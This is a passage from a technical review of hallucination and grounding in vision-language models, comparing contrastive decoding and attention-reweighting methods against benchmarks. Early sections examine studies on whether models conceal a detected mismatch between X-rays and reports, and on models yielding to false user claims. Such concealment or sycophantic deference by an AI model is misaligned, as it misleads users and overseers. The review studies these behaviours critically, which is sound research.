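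They tested the two hypotheses with the chest X-rays and reports described earlier. In the main version of the test, the models could also answer that the X-ray was inconclusive. None of the four models ever chose "contradicts" for an incorrect report. This result means little for the two LLaVA models, because 26% to 79% of their answers didn't follow the required format.

Eldagla and colleagues then tested whether a linear probe could distinguish correct pairs from incorrect ones using the models' internal values. In InternVL2-8B, the probe's AUROC was 63.8%, where 50% is chance. BiomedCLIP, a simpler model that scores how well a medical image and text match, reached 59.5%. They conclude that the models do register the mismatch.

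The signal is weak and may not depend on the X-rays at all. The incorrect pairs consist of 257 normal X-rays with abnormal reports and 481 abnormal X-rays with normal reports. There are also 738 correct pairs, the same total, so they probably use the same X-rays. If so, 65% of the reports in the correct pairs describe something abnormal, compared with 35% in the incorrect pairs. A classifier that checked only whether the report was abnormal would reach an AUROC of 65%, and the probes reached 64% to 65% in all four models. Eldagla and colleagues leave a text-only control to future work.

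The same problem affects their steering test. They added the average difference between the internal values for incorrect and correct pairs to InternVL2-8B's activations while it answered, reasoning that this should bring out any contradiction the model had detected but didn't report. "Contradicts" stayed at 0% however strongly they steered, while "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%. But if the added vector mainly represents a normal report, it wouldn't reveal such a contradiction.

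Removing the "inconclusive" option in the forced-choice test described earlier didn't lead the models to report a contradiction either. This is evidence against concealment, but there is little evidence for uncertainty either. Qwen2-VL classified the incorrect report as supported by the X-ray at least 99% of the time. In InternVL2-8B, the spread of the output probabilities, a direct measure of uncertainty, didn't distinguish incorrect pairs from correct ones. Attention to the image was slightly lower for incorrect pairs (AUROC 43.8%), but this could reflect differences between the reports.

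A simpler explanation is that the models can't read chest X-rays well enough and answer "supports" by default. Asking them whether each X-ray was normal, without a report, would have tested this. Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check the models' ability, so the results don't show whether the cause was concealment or uncertainty.

The additive rules suggest another possibility, that the photo does push the model towards "red" but the user's claim pushes it harder towards "blue". The model would then be using the photo, and would not be hiding an answer it had already settled on.

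### The same pressure without an image

Language models also give in to false claims when no image is involved. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 400 multiple-choice humanities questions. Unlike the X-ray study, it started with questions the model could answer, using only those on which the model gave the right answer a probability above 80%.

They then added false claims from a user or from other language models. They counted an answer as flipped if the model's internal state at layer 25 was closer to its typical state for the wrong answer than for the right one.

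| Text added to the question | Flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| User insists on a wrong answer | 44.0 |
| The same, repeated to match the length of the next prompt | 45.5 |
| User's message quotes three models that agree on the wrong answer | 75.8 |
| The same three statements, placed in the model's own earlier turns | 97.8 |
| User's message quotes two models that are wrong and one that is right | 5.3 |

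Repeating the user's claim made almost no difference, so the length of the text had little effect here. The same false statements did more harm as the model's own earlier replies than in a user's message. This fits the image-swap tests, where models kept following reasoning they had already written. But the statements did just as much harm when they appeared as tool output (98%), so the effect isn't specific to the model's own words. A single correct statement removed most of the harm, even without an argument. A system message telling the model to be sceptical of other models' claims cut the rate from 76% to 11% when other models were quoted, but only from 64% to 50% when the wrong answer was simply stated.

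To find where the three models' claims took effect, the researchers copied internal states from a run without the claims into a run with them. Copying at layer 12 or earlier didn't help. It began to help at layer 14, and from layer 18 onwards it restored about 97% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The false answer therefore enters between layers 14 and 18 of 32. It enters through attention, and the feed-forward steps don't measurably contribute.

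That is 44% to 56% of the model's depth, slightly before image evidence reaches the answer position in most vision-language models. In the three LLaVA models, an answer stated in a sentence also emerged one or two layers earlier than an answer shown in a picture. Kumarappan and Mujoo traced only the claims of the three quoted models. A single user's claim may work differently, and a simpler layer-by-layer check found no clear starting point for it.

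Base models gave in at least as often as instruction-tuned ones in 10 of 12 comparisons, so instruction tuning is unlikely to be the original cause of this behaviour in language models. However, Sethuraman and colleagues found that tuned models agreed more often with false claims about videos.

The study also provides some evidence against the idea that the right answer stays intact but hidden. When the researchers reset the 100 internal features that the claims had changed most, the wrong answer's probability fell by 21.9 points, but the right answer's rose by only 3.5. Most of the difference went to other wrong answers. If the right answer had been intact, its probability should have risen more. However, the researchers reset the features at only one layer, which may not have removed all of the claims' influence.

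There was no image in these experiments, so lost attention to an image can't explain the results. If false claims work the same way in vision-language models, the drop in image attention under pressure could be only a side effect of heads attending more to the user's claim. But the language model had learned the right answers in training, whereas a vision-language model can get the colour of a bus only from the photo. Shifting attention from the photo to the user's claim could therefore also reduce the information the model gets about the colour.

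## Can contrasting a clear image with a degraded one restore grounding?

If a model roughly adds the contributions of the image and the text, one way to restore grounding is to estimate the image's contribution and give it more weight. Contrastive decoding does this without retraining. It runs the model on the original image and on a degraded copy, then raises the scores of the tokens whose scores drop most when the image is degraded.

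### Visual contrastive decoding

In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add random noise to a copy of the image. They reason that a model relies more on its language prior when it can hardly see the image. In one of their examples, a photo shows a black banana, and the model increasingly favours "yellow" and "green" as the photo gets noisier.

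At every step of the reply, the model scores each candidate token $y$ twice, with the same text both times. The method, which they call VCD, combines the two logits:

$$s(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{clear}}(y) - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noised}}(y)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the contrast, and Leng and colleagues use $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the model is describing the red bus. With the clear photo, "bus" has a logit of 2.0 and "car" has 2.5, so the wrong word scores higher. With the noised photo, "bus" falls to 0.5 but "car" only to 2.4. The contrasted score is $2 \times 2.0 - 0.5 = 3.5$ for "bus" and $2 \times 2.5 - 2.4 = 2.6$ for "car", so "bus" now scores higher.

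"Bus" scores higher than "car" after the contrast because the noise lowered the logit of "bus" by 1.5 and that of "car" by only 0.1. If the noise had lowered the logit of "car" more than that of "bus", the contrast would have strengthened the wrong word.

Subtraction can also promote an absurd token that happens to score even lower with the noised photo. A plausibility filter therefore removes every token whose probability with the clear photo is less than a tenth of the top token's. This is equivalent to removing tokens whose logits are more than about 2.3 ($\ln 10$) below the top token's.

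### What happens to the user's claim

Now suppose the user has insisted that the bus is blue. Let the text contribute $t$ to the margin of "red" over "blue", and the photo $m$. The clear run has a margin of $t + m$. If the noise removes everything the photo contributes but leaves the effect of the text unchanged, the noised run has a margin of $t$. The contrast then gives

$$(1+\alpha)(t + m) - \alpha t = t + (1+\alpha)\,m$$

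The photo's contribution grows, while the user's influence stays the same. In the earlier example, the model preferred "blue" by five logits without the photo and by one with it, so $t = -5$ and $m = 4$. At $\alpha = 1$ the margin becomes $-5 + 8 = 3$, and the model correctly answers "red".

If the text has also weakened the use of the photo, so that $m$ is only 1, the margin becomes $-5 + 2 = -3$ and the answer is still "blue". Without the plausibility filter, raising $\alpha$ above 4 would change the answer to "red". But "red" is now four logits behind "blue" in the clear run, so the filter removes it before the comparison, whatever the value of $\alpha$. When $m$ is zero, the contrast doesn't change the margin, even without the filter.

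The text may not have the same effect in both runs, however. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Contrast*, studied this with an instruction that allows the model to answer "unknown". If the text contributes $t_c$ with the clear image and $t_n$ with the noised one, the result is

$$t_c + \alpha\,(t_c - t_n) + (1+\alpha)\,m$$

They found that models usually respond more strongly to the instruction when the image is noisy, presumably because the models are less certain. The subtraction then removes part of the instruction's effect, and the models name a wrong dish when they should abstain.

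A false claim might lose some of its influence in the same way. If the claim that the bus is blue contributed −5 with the clear photo and −6 with the noised one, the margin in the second example would be −2 instead of −3. A user's correct claim would also lose some influence, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on whether a claim is true.

Zhang and colleagues also confirmed that the filter matters. In 875 test cases, no "unknown" token survived when the run used for filtering lacked the instruction, but about a third survived when the instruction was present. Their method adds a third run, without the instruction, to compute the image contrast separately. This keeps the instruction's effect at its original size and takes about 1.4 times as long as contrastive decoding with the instruction in both runs. The method suits instructions the model should follow, but if applied to a false claim,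 it would preserve the claim's full influence.

### The original gains

Leng and colleagues tested VCD on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. Accuracy on POPE rose by 0.9 to 5.8 points in all 27 combinations of model, photo collection and type of absent object. For LLaVA-1.5 on the COCO photo collection, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 87.7% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 79.0% to 80.9% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the photo.

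The baseline in these tests was sampling, which picks each token at random according to its probability, so a model that gives the right answer a probability of 90% will still answer wrongly one time in ten. Greedy decoding avoids these random errors by always picking the most probable token. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 87.1% with greedy decoding alone on the same COCO test with random objects, nearly as high as it had scored with VCD.

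Yin and colleagues attribute VCD's gains to two side effects. The first is that VCD makes "yes" answers more likely. Given a noised photo, LLaVA-1.5-7B mostly fails to detect the object and answers "no", so subtracting that run's logits favors "yes" whether or not the object is there. This improves the model's score on COCO, where it otherwise answers "yes" too rarely.

To show this, they built two controls that don't improve how the model uses the image. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The results below are percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO with greedy decoding.

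| Method | Accuracy, random objects | "Yes" answers | Accuracy, co-occurring objects | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 | 39.2 | 83.6 | 42.6 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 81.9 | 53.1 |
| Prompt asks for "yes" | 87.6 | 40.2 | 83.7 | 44.0 |
| Close calls become "yes" | 89.6 | 44.2 | 83.6 | 50.1 |

The control that answers "yes" in close cases beat VCD on both tests. On the other two photo collections in POPE, VCD was 0.7 to 3.3 points less accurate than greedy decoding in all twelve comparisons with LLaVA-1.5-7B and 13B.

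The second side effect comes from the plausibility filter. If a model gives "no" a probability of 91% and "yes" 9%, the filter deletes "yes", so sampling can only return "no". Yin and colleagues applied the filter to ordinary sampling without any contrast and concluded that it accounts for nearly all of VCD's gain. This holds in some of their tests, such as the one on GQA photos with co-occurring objects, where the filter added 1.2 points and VCD 1.3. But on COCO with random objects, the filter added 1.8 points and VCD 4.2. VCD also increased the share of "yes" answers in that test from 40% to 46%, so the first side effect probably explains much of the remaining gain.

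InstructBLIP, which Yin and colleagues didn't test, fits the explanation less well. In the original results on COCO with random objects, the share of its "yes" answers that were right rose from 81.7% to 88.6%, while the share of present objects it found stayed almost the same. A push towards "yes" can't produce that result, though less random sampling might.

### Does the contrast carry any information about hallucination?

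*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested whether visual contrastive decoding (VCD) affects wrong answers differently from right ones in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The test used the POPE questions about COCO photos that the model had answered with "yes", 257 wrongly and 3,453 correctly. A useful contrast should push the wrong answers away from "yes" and leave the right ones alone. VCD pushed both groups towards "yes" by similar amounts, 3.3 logits for the wrong answers and 3.6 for the right ones. The size of the push distinguished the groups no better than chance (AUROC 52%), and 96.5% of the wrong answers moved further towards "yes".

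The noised run seems to be a poor stand-in for the language prior. A probe of its internal values could still predict fairly well whether the object was present (AUROC 78%), so the subtraction removes part of the image's contribution. Bendre and colleagues then replaced VCD's adjustments with a single constant added to the "yes" margin of every question. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, compared with 85.5% for greedy decoding, and also beat VCD. They picked the constant on the same questions, which slightly inflates its accuracy, but it contains no information about any photo.

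Their caption tests also cover newer models. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one invented object.

| Model | Sampling | VCD, including its filter | Filter alone | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.4 | 57.2 | 53.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.2 | 28.8 | 23.5 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 33.5 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 29.4 |

VCD did worse than its own filter alone in all three models, so the contrast evidently added invented objects. Greedy decoding was best throughout and needs only one run.

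Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) give a partial reply in *CONCOR*. They agree that POPE and caption scores mix several effects, so they measured the contrast directly. They built 2,000 multiple-choice questions from COCO photos, most with one object that is present and four that aren't, and compared the logits of the real and absent objects before any filtering. VCD improved the real object's position in only 42% of the questions, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Raising $\alpha$ to 3 lowered it to 63.3%.

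Other versions did much better on the same questions. Instruction contrastive decoding, which weakens the prompt with a misleading instruction and leaves the image unchanged, reached 77.5% accuracy. SID, whose second run keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention, reached 81.5%. AvisC, which also uses attention to alter the image tokens, reached 83.1%, and its contrast favoured the real object in 98% of questions. On InstructBLIP-7B, the instruction method lowered accuracy from 47.2% to 41.7%, but AvisC raised it to 71.3%.

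These results are evidence against the broadest form of the critique, that no contrastive method helps, but they support the critique of VCD. However, because the accuracies come from sampling, some of the gains may only reflect higher probabilities for options the model already favoured. Greedy decoding would also provide those gains.

### When the contrast fades during a reply

The choice of degraded input matters, but no single choice works best everywhere. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared noise, a missing image, a very low-resolution image and an image edited to include the object in question. The edited image helped InstructBLIP most on POPE but hardly helped LLaVA-1.5.

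Degrading only the image also becomes less effective in long replies. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that a model's next-token probabilities depend less on the image as the reply grows. The words already written describe the image, so a run without the image predicts the next word almost as well as a run with it. In the formula for the bus, $m$ approaches zero, so the contrast has little to amplify late in a caption, where invented objects tend to appear.

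CRoPS therefore also removes text from one of its comparison runs. That run has no image and keeps only the prompt and reply tokens that received the least attention in an early layer, starting at 10 tokens and rising towards 40. Another run keeps all the text but only the least-attended image tokens, as in SID. The combined score is

$$\log p_t = (1 + \alpha + \alpha_t)\log p_t^{\text{full}} - \alpha \log p_t^{\text{weak image}} - \alpha_t \log p_t^{\text{weak text}}$$

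with $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha_t = e^{0.02t} - 1$, where $t$ here is the number of the token, not the text's contribution. The second weight is about 1 at token 35, 6.4 at token 100 and 54 at token 200. Late in a long caption, the contrast therefore largely decides among the tokens that pass the plausibility filter. (The pseudocode in the appendix swaps the two weights, so the equation may not match the code exactly.)

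With CRoPS, all four models invented objects in fewer captions than with the other contrastive methods. The figures are again the percentage of captions with an invented object. M3ID is an earlier method that runs the model a second time without the image.

| Model | Sampling | VCD | M3ID | CRoPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 47.1 | 39.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.2 | 49.5 | 45.5 | 38.5 |
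| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 37.4 | 36.4 | 36.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.2 | 29.0 | 28.8 | 26.9 |

With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of real objects that the captions mentioned also rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.3%, so the improvement didn't come from captions that mentioned less. Removing text seems to matter, because simply combining M3ID with SID left an invented object in 45.1% of captions.

The baseline was again sampling, this time restricted to the most probable tokens. CRoPS's improvement on LLaVA-1.5-7B is too large for greedy decoding to explain, since Bendre and colleagues measured 50.0% with greedy decoding from almost the same starting point. It is less clear that CRoPS does better than greedy decoding on newer models. In their tests, greedy decoding lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate by 8.4 points, while CRoPS lowered the older Qwen2-VL-7B's rate by 6.3 points.

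CRoPS also raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE accuracy on COCO from 81.7% to 83.9%, but that is below the 85.5% Bendre and colleagues report for greedy decoding. The comparison is approximate because the prompts may differ.

The extra runs slow generation. On the caption test with LLaVA-1.5-7B, sampling took 215 seconds, VCD 550 and CRoPS 652. Anand and colleagues say CRoPS takes only a little longer than VCD because the run with little text has a short input.

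In a conversation, removing text from the comparison could backfire. If the removed text includes the claim that the bus is blue, the claim appears only in the full run, and the contrast amplifies its effect along with the photo's. With a weight of 1, the margin becomes $2(t + m)$. In the example with $t = -5$ and $m = 4$, the margin goes from −1 to −2, whereas VCD would reverse the answer.

Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of amplification with their instruction. When they included the instruction only in the run with the clear image, LLaVA-Mistral answered "unknown" to about three quarters of all questions, often without good reason. Contrasting neutral and leading versions of the user's question would target the claim more directly.

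### Removing the objects instead of adding noise

*Mask What Matters* (Chen, Liu and Qiu, 2026) keeps VCD's formula but changes the degraded image. Random noise weakens everything in a photo to some extent, whereas this method tries to remove the objects. It finds them with DINO, a vision model trained without labels, whose attention tends to focus on objects. It then covers the regions with the most attention, 80% of the photo by default, with the photo's average colour.

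The mask doesn't depend on the question, so DINO has to process each photo only once and a chatbot could reuse the mask for every turn. The vision-language model still has to run twice for each token, as in VCD. The mask can also fail to cover the detail the user asks about. If the user asks about a small sign in the background and the sign stays visible, the model can read it in both runs and the contrast amplifies it less.

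The table gives POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B in percent.

| Absent objects | Regular decoding | VCD | Object mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Common | 80.8 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Co-occurring | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.9 |

With Qwen-VL, the object mask gained 1.8 to 1.9 points over regular decoding, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for VCD. The gains in LLaVA-1.5 probably don't come from a push towards "yes", because the accuracy and F1 scores together imply that the share of "yes" answers stayed about the same.

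Greedy decoding could explain most of the object mask's gain. The mask improved on regular decoding by 4.8, 4.9 and 4.5 points, but the scores for regular decoding are close to those other groups report for sampling. Averaged over the same three photo collections, the results from Yin and colleagues imply that switching from sampling to greedy decoding improves this model by 4.4, 5.0 and 4.4 points. The labels differ slightly because Chen and colleagues used the corrected RePOPE labels for COCO, but greedy decoding seems to provide nearly the whole gain without extra computation.

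The size of the mask also made little difference. On COCO, F1 with random objects was 90.0% when the mask covered 20% of the photo and 90.5% when it covered 80%. If the gain came from hiding the right object, a mask four times as large should have changed it more.

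## Can turning up attention to image tokens restore grounding?

Contrastive decoding corrects the scores at the end of the network. Attention reweighting acts earlier, by changing how much the heads attend to the image while the model runs. The simplest version adds the same number, $\ln\gamma$, to every image token's score before the softmax. This multiplies each image token's weight by $\gamma$ before normalisation, so an image with a share $s$ of the attention ends up with

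$$s' = \frac{\gamma s}{1 - s + \gamma s}$$

With $s = 6.7\%$ and $\gamma = 3$, the share rises to $0.201 / 1.134 = 17.7\%$. It less than triples because the weights must still sum to one. Every other token, including those in the question, loses about 12% of its attention.

The boost also multiplies attention to every part of the image by the same factor, so a background patch that had twice as much attention as the red bus still has twice as much afterwards. Open models often attend heavily to background patches that hardly affect their output, so much of the added attention may be wasted.

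### The first methods

Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024) introduced PAI, which boosts all image tokens in all heads. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes PAI as scaling the image tokens by 1.5 before the softmax, then contrasting the result with a run that has no image. In that paper's tests on six sets of yes-or-no questions, PAI changed LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by less than one point, usually downwards.

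OPERA, which Huang, Dong and colleagues introduced in the same year, leaves attention unchanged and uses it to choose between candidate replies. It is a form of beam search, which develops several partial replies at once. According to Fazli and colleagues, OPERA penalises candidates that rely too heavily on a few tokens.

### Boosting only when the model is unsure

Fazli and colleagues developed a more selective method with two steps. The first evens out attention across the image. They show the model a meaningless picture, record how much attention each image position receives, and partly cancel that pattern in the first 10 layers when the model processes a real photo. The second step boosts the image only when the most probable next token has a probability $p$ below 25%. It multiplies the image scores by

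$$\lambda = p + 1.5\,(1 - p)$$

The strength barely changes with the model's confidence, because $\lambda$ is always between 1.375 and 1.5 when $p$ is below 25%. As written, the formula would also lower attention to patches with negative scores, since multiplying −2 by 1.5 gives −3.

This method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions that contained an invented object from 55.2% to 39.2%. The captions covered as many of the real objects as before but were about a fifth shorter. Shortening alone could remove some invented objects, because they tend to appear late in a caption. But on AMBER, another caption test, the share of replies with hallucinations fell from 31.0% to 19.7% even when the researchers capped every reply at 64 tokens, so shortening is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

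The POPE results are weaker. On questions about absent objects that often co-occur with those in the photo, LLaVA's accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. The accuracy and F1 scores imply that the model recognised 83% of the objects present, up from 74%, but also reported 21% of the absent ones, up from 14%. Much of the change therefore came from the model answering "yes" more often.

### Choosing which patches to boost

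Context-aware Attention Intervention, or CAI, also tries to boost the relevant patches more than the others. Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) present it in *See Only When Needed*. In the late layers, they convert the residual stream into next-token probabilities. If the entropy of these probabilities is above a threshold, the next layer changes each image score $A_j$ to

$$A_j' = A_j + w_j\,|A_j|, \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-c_j}}$$

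where $c_j$ is the cosine similarity between the patch's vector and the current token's vector at the start of the network. Unlike plain multiplication, this raises negative scores too.

The weights $w_j$ distinguish only weakly between patches. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so $w_j$ can only range from 0.27 to 0.73. A patch with no similarity to the current token still gets a weight of 0.5.

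The table compares CAI with PAI on LLaVA-1.5. Higher scores are better for POPE and MME, and lower ones for captions.

| Method | POPE accuracy (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 74.8 | 56.6 | 588 |
| PAI, attention only | 74.6 | 54.8 | 582 |
| CAI, attention only | 77.1 | 43.6 | 608 |
| PAI with contrastive decoding | 75.8 | 54.0 | 603 |
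| CAI with contrastive decoding | 83.7 | 39.6 | 660 |

Selective boosting did better than uniform boosting even without contrastive decoding. Lei and colleagues conclude that uniform boosting brings in irrelevant evidence. But CAI also acts only in late layers and only when the model's uncertainty is high, and their ablations don't include a version that boosts all patches equally under the same conditions. These restrictions could therefore account for the whole advantage.

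The versions with contrastive decoding are harder to compare. Lei and colleagues used a contrast coefficient of about 3 for CAI, whereas PAI's recommended value is 1.1. They also tuned CAI's settings on some of the questions used for the scores in the POPE column.

On a COCO photo test where the absent objects asked about often appear with those shown, the full CAI method reduced false "yes" answers from about 35% to 17%, while correct "yes" answers fell only from 87% to 83%. A simple shift towards "no" would probably have lost more correct "yes" answers. But CAI's accuracy, 82.8%, is slightly below the 83.6% that Yin and colleagues measured for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding alone. The prompts may differ, but CAI's large gain evidently depends on a weak baseline.

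CAI helped InstructBLIP much less, lowering the share of captions with an invented object from 54.2% to 52.8%. It also can't correct confident mistakes. In one example, the model's entropy was so low when it mentioned a nonexistent plane that the boost never switched on.

*Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important* (Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VisFlow, which increases attention to image patches that receive a lot of attention from other patches. With LLaVA-1.5, VisFlow reached an F1 score of 84.4% on the co-occurring POPE questions, compared with 77.8% for PAI. However, it also reduces attention to the system message and nearby text, so the gain may not come from the choice of patches. On POPE, VisFlow even multiplied attention to the image's attention sinks by 20, the same factor it used for the patches considered informative.

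Directing attention to the right image patch doesn't guarantee better answers either. When Vankadaru and DuTell redirected attention to the relevant object, accuracy on ordinary photographs barely changed.

### Giving surplus attention somewhere to go

FarSight, which Tang and colleagues designed to counter the attention sinks they found in punctuation and background patches, changes the causal mask. It gives later positions scores of $-\sigma, -2\sigma, -3\sigma$ and so on instead of minus infinity, computes the softmax, and then sets their weights to zero. The model still can't read later tokens, but these positions can absorb attention that might otherwise go to sinks. The weight from position $i$ to an earlier position $j$ becomes

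$$\alpha_{i,j} = \frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{i,m}} + Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{k=1}^{n-i} e^{-k\sigma}$$

where $s_{i,j}$ is the ordinary attention score and $n$ is the length of the sequence.

$Z_i$ shrinks the weights of all the real tokens by the same factor, so it doesn't directly raise the image's attention relative to the text. With the recommended $\sigma$ of 0.8, $Z_i$ also never exceeds 0.82, which is less than a single real token with a score of zero contributes. It can therefore matter only in heads where every real token has a very low score.

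Unlike the equations, the published pseudocode also multiplies the real scores by $\sigma$. This difference could matter more because it flattens the attention pattern, taking weight away from the tokens with the highest scores. If the experiments used the pseudocode, flattening may explain part of the benefit.

The share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with at least one invented object fell from 48.0% to 41.6%, but the share of mentioned objects that were invented hardly changed (13.9% to 13.2%). This could happen if the captions mentioned fewer objects, but the main results don't include recall or caption length, which would help check this.

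FarSight also raised POPE accuracy by 3.3 to 3.8 points and improved results on several general benchmarks, so the gains aren't limited to captions. Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate descriptions of 600 photos for grammar, fluency and naturalness, and found that FarSight preserved the quality of the text.

### Taking attention from the system message

Most of these methods assume that the image gets too little attention. Chan and colleagues tested this by moving attention between the image, the user's question, and the "system" part, which is everything before the image, including the attention sink at the first token. Earlier studies found that the system part often receives more than 70% of the attention.

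In the last quarter of LLaVA-1.5-7B (layers 25 to 32), they moved all the attention from one part of the input to another. They tested the model on sets of paired questions in which a small change to the image or the wording changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The table gives percentages for HallusionBench, where "yes" is the correct answer to 42.2% of the questions.

| Change in the last eight layers | Accuracy | Both questions in a pair correct | "Yes" answers |
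|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 9.8 | 89.8 |
| System attention removed, not reassigned | 45.7 | 10.0 | 89.3 |
| Question to image | 47.2 | 10.2 | 83.4 |
| System to image | 51.5 | 15.1 | 65.8 |
| System to image and question | 53.3 | 19.1 | 59.6 |
| System to question | 58.0 | 23.3 | 39.1 |

Moving attention from the system part to the question helped most, raising accuracy by 12.4 points, compared with 5.9 points when the same attention was moved to the image. Moving it to the question also worked better on three other benchmarks, by 1.3 to 2.5 points, and the two were nearly equal on a fourth. This is good evidence that the image is not the only part of the input that lacks attention in these layers.

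Comparing the system part with the question as a source of attention is less fair, because the system part usually receives much more attention and taking all of it is a larger intervention. If the system part receives 80% of a head's attention, redistributing all of it to the image and the question in proportion to their existing weights makes both weights five times as large.

### Better grounding or fewer "yes" answers?

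Answering "no" to every HallusionBench question would give an accuracy of 57.8%, almost the same as the best transfer. The model wasn't answering "no" every time, because it got both questions right in some pairs, which that strategy would never do. But its accuracy and share of "yes" answers imply that it answered "yes" to 47% of the questions where that was correct, down from 92%.

The next table applies the same calculation to all six benchmarks, using the transfer from the system part to both the image and the question. The arrows show the change in percent.

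| Benchmark | Accuracy | "Yes" when correct | "Yes" when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEAF | 83.7 → 88.4 | 92 → 81 | 20 → 8 |
| HallusionBench | 45.6 → 53.3 | 92 → 65 | 88 → 55 |
| NaturalBench | 60.2 → 66.0 | 96 → 83 | 75 → 51 |
| SugarCrepe | 57.5 → 62.8 | 100 → 98 | 85 → 73 |
| Winoground | 53.4 → 57.9 | 99 → 83 | 92 → 68 |
| MME | 79.0 → 72.8 | 71 → 52 | 13 → 6 |

"Yes" answers became less common whether "yes" was right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates a general lean towards "yes" from the ability to tell questions whose correct answer is "yes" from those whose correct answer is "no". It measures that ability with $d'$, which is zero when a model can't distinguish them. On NaturalBench, accuracy rose by nearly six points while $d'$ went from about 1.05 to 0.93. On the other benchmarks, $d'$ changed little on four and fell on Winoground. Most of these gains could therefore come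 from making "no" more likely on every question.

This also explains why MME was the exception. LLaVA already answered "yes" to only 42% of MME questions, when the correct share was 50%, so pushing it towards "no" made its answers worse. On POPE, the transfer helped only with questions about absent objects that often appear alongside objects in the image, where the model had answered "yes" too often. Chan and colleagues propose instead that attention to the system part makes the model rely on a coarse overall impression, which is enough for MME but not for questions about fine details.

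Two of their other tests suggest that the effect is specific to "yes" and "no". On NaturalBench questions with options A and B, the transfer raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. For an image of a pizza topped with strawberries, the transfer changed the model's answer about whether the scene was normal from "yes" to "no", but the model's explanation had already called the topping unconventional when its answer was still "yes".

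The results also vary between models. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, moving the system part's attention to the image worked about as well as moving it to the question. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, splitting it between the two no longer helped consistently, although moving all of it to either one still did on the two benchmarks reported. In Qwen2-VL-7B, splitting it changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points, while moving attention from the question to the image lowered accuracy on all six benchmarks.

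Transferring too much attention can also break a model. LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy on MME fell from 75.7% to 40.6%, below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many replies no longer contained a usable "yes" or "no". When Chan and colleagues intervened in every layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, moving more than 30% of the attention tended to stop the model from working properly.

### Weakening the text inside a head

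An attention weight doesn't show whether the information a head passes on supports the right answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Causal Route Gating* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a head's contribution before changing it. A head's output is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into a part from the image tokens, called the visual route, and a part from the text tokens, called the text route.

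Let $\ell(g_v, g_t)$ be the model's score for its current choice, where $g_v$ and $g_t$ multiply the two routes in one head. The effects of the routes are

$$\Delta_v = \ell(1,1) - \ell(0,1), \qquad \Delta_t = \ell(1,1) - \ell(1,0)$$

A positive effect means the route supports the choice. Measuring every head this way would take thousands of runs, so Cheng and colleagues estimate all the effects from one run and one gradient calculation. They compared the estimates with exact measurements for 1,600 combinations of head and question, and the estimates had both signs right in 86.7% of them.

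Suppose the model is about to write "blue" for the red bus, and in one head the visual route lowers the score of "blue" while the text route raises it. Causal Route Gating (CRG) multiplies that head's text route by a number between 0 and 0.5. If the visual route instead raises the word's score and the text route lowers it, the multiplier is between 0.5 and 1. CRG changes only the few conflicting heads where the text has the largest effect relative to the image. It doesn't change the visual route, so it doesn't amplify irrelevant patches.

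Cheng and colleagues also found that, across heads and questions, the share of attention on the image had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the size of the visual route's effect. Even in the cases with the most attention to the image, the visual route pushed against "yes" about half the time. Pushing against "yes" is often right, since about half of the correct answers on POPE are "no", but they present this result as evidence that high attention can be harmful.

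The caption results are the strongest of any method in this section. The share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with an invented object fell from 52.8% to 34.2%, while the captions became slightly longer and mentioned 77.8% of the real objects, up from 77.3%. For Qwen-VL-Chat, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 50.2% to 32.4%, and the share of real objects mentioned rose from 76.4% to 81.6%. Neither shorter captions nor a shift away from answering "yes" can explain these gains.

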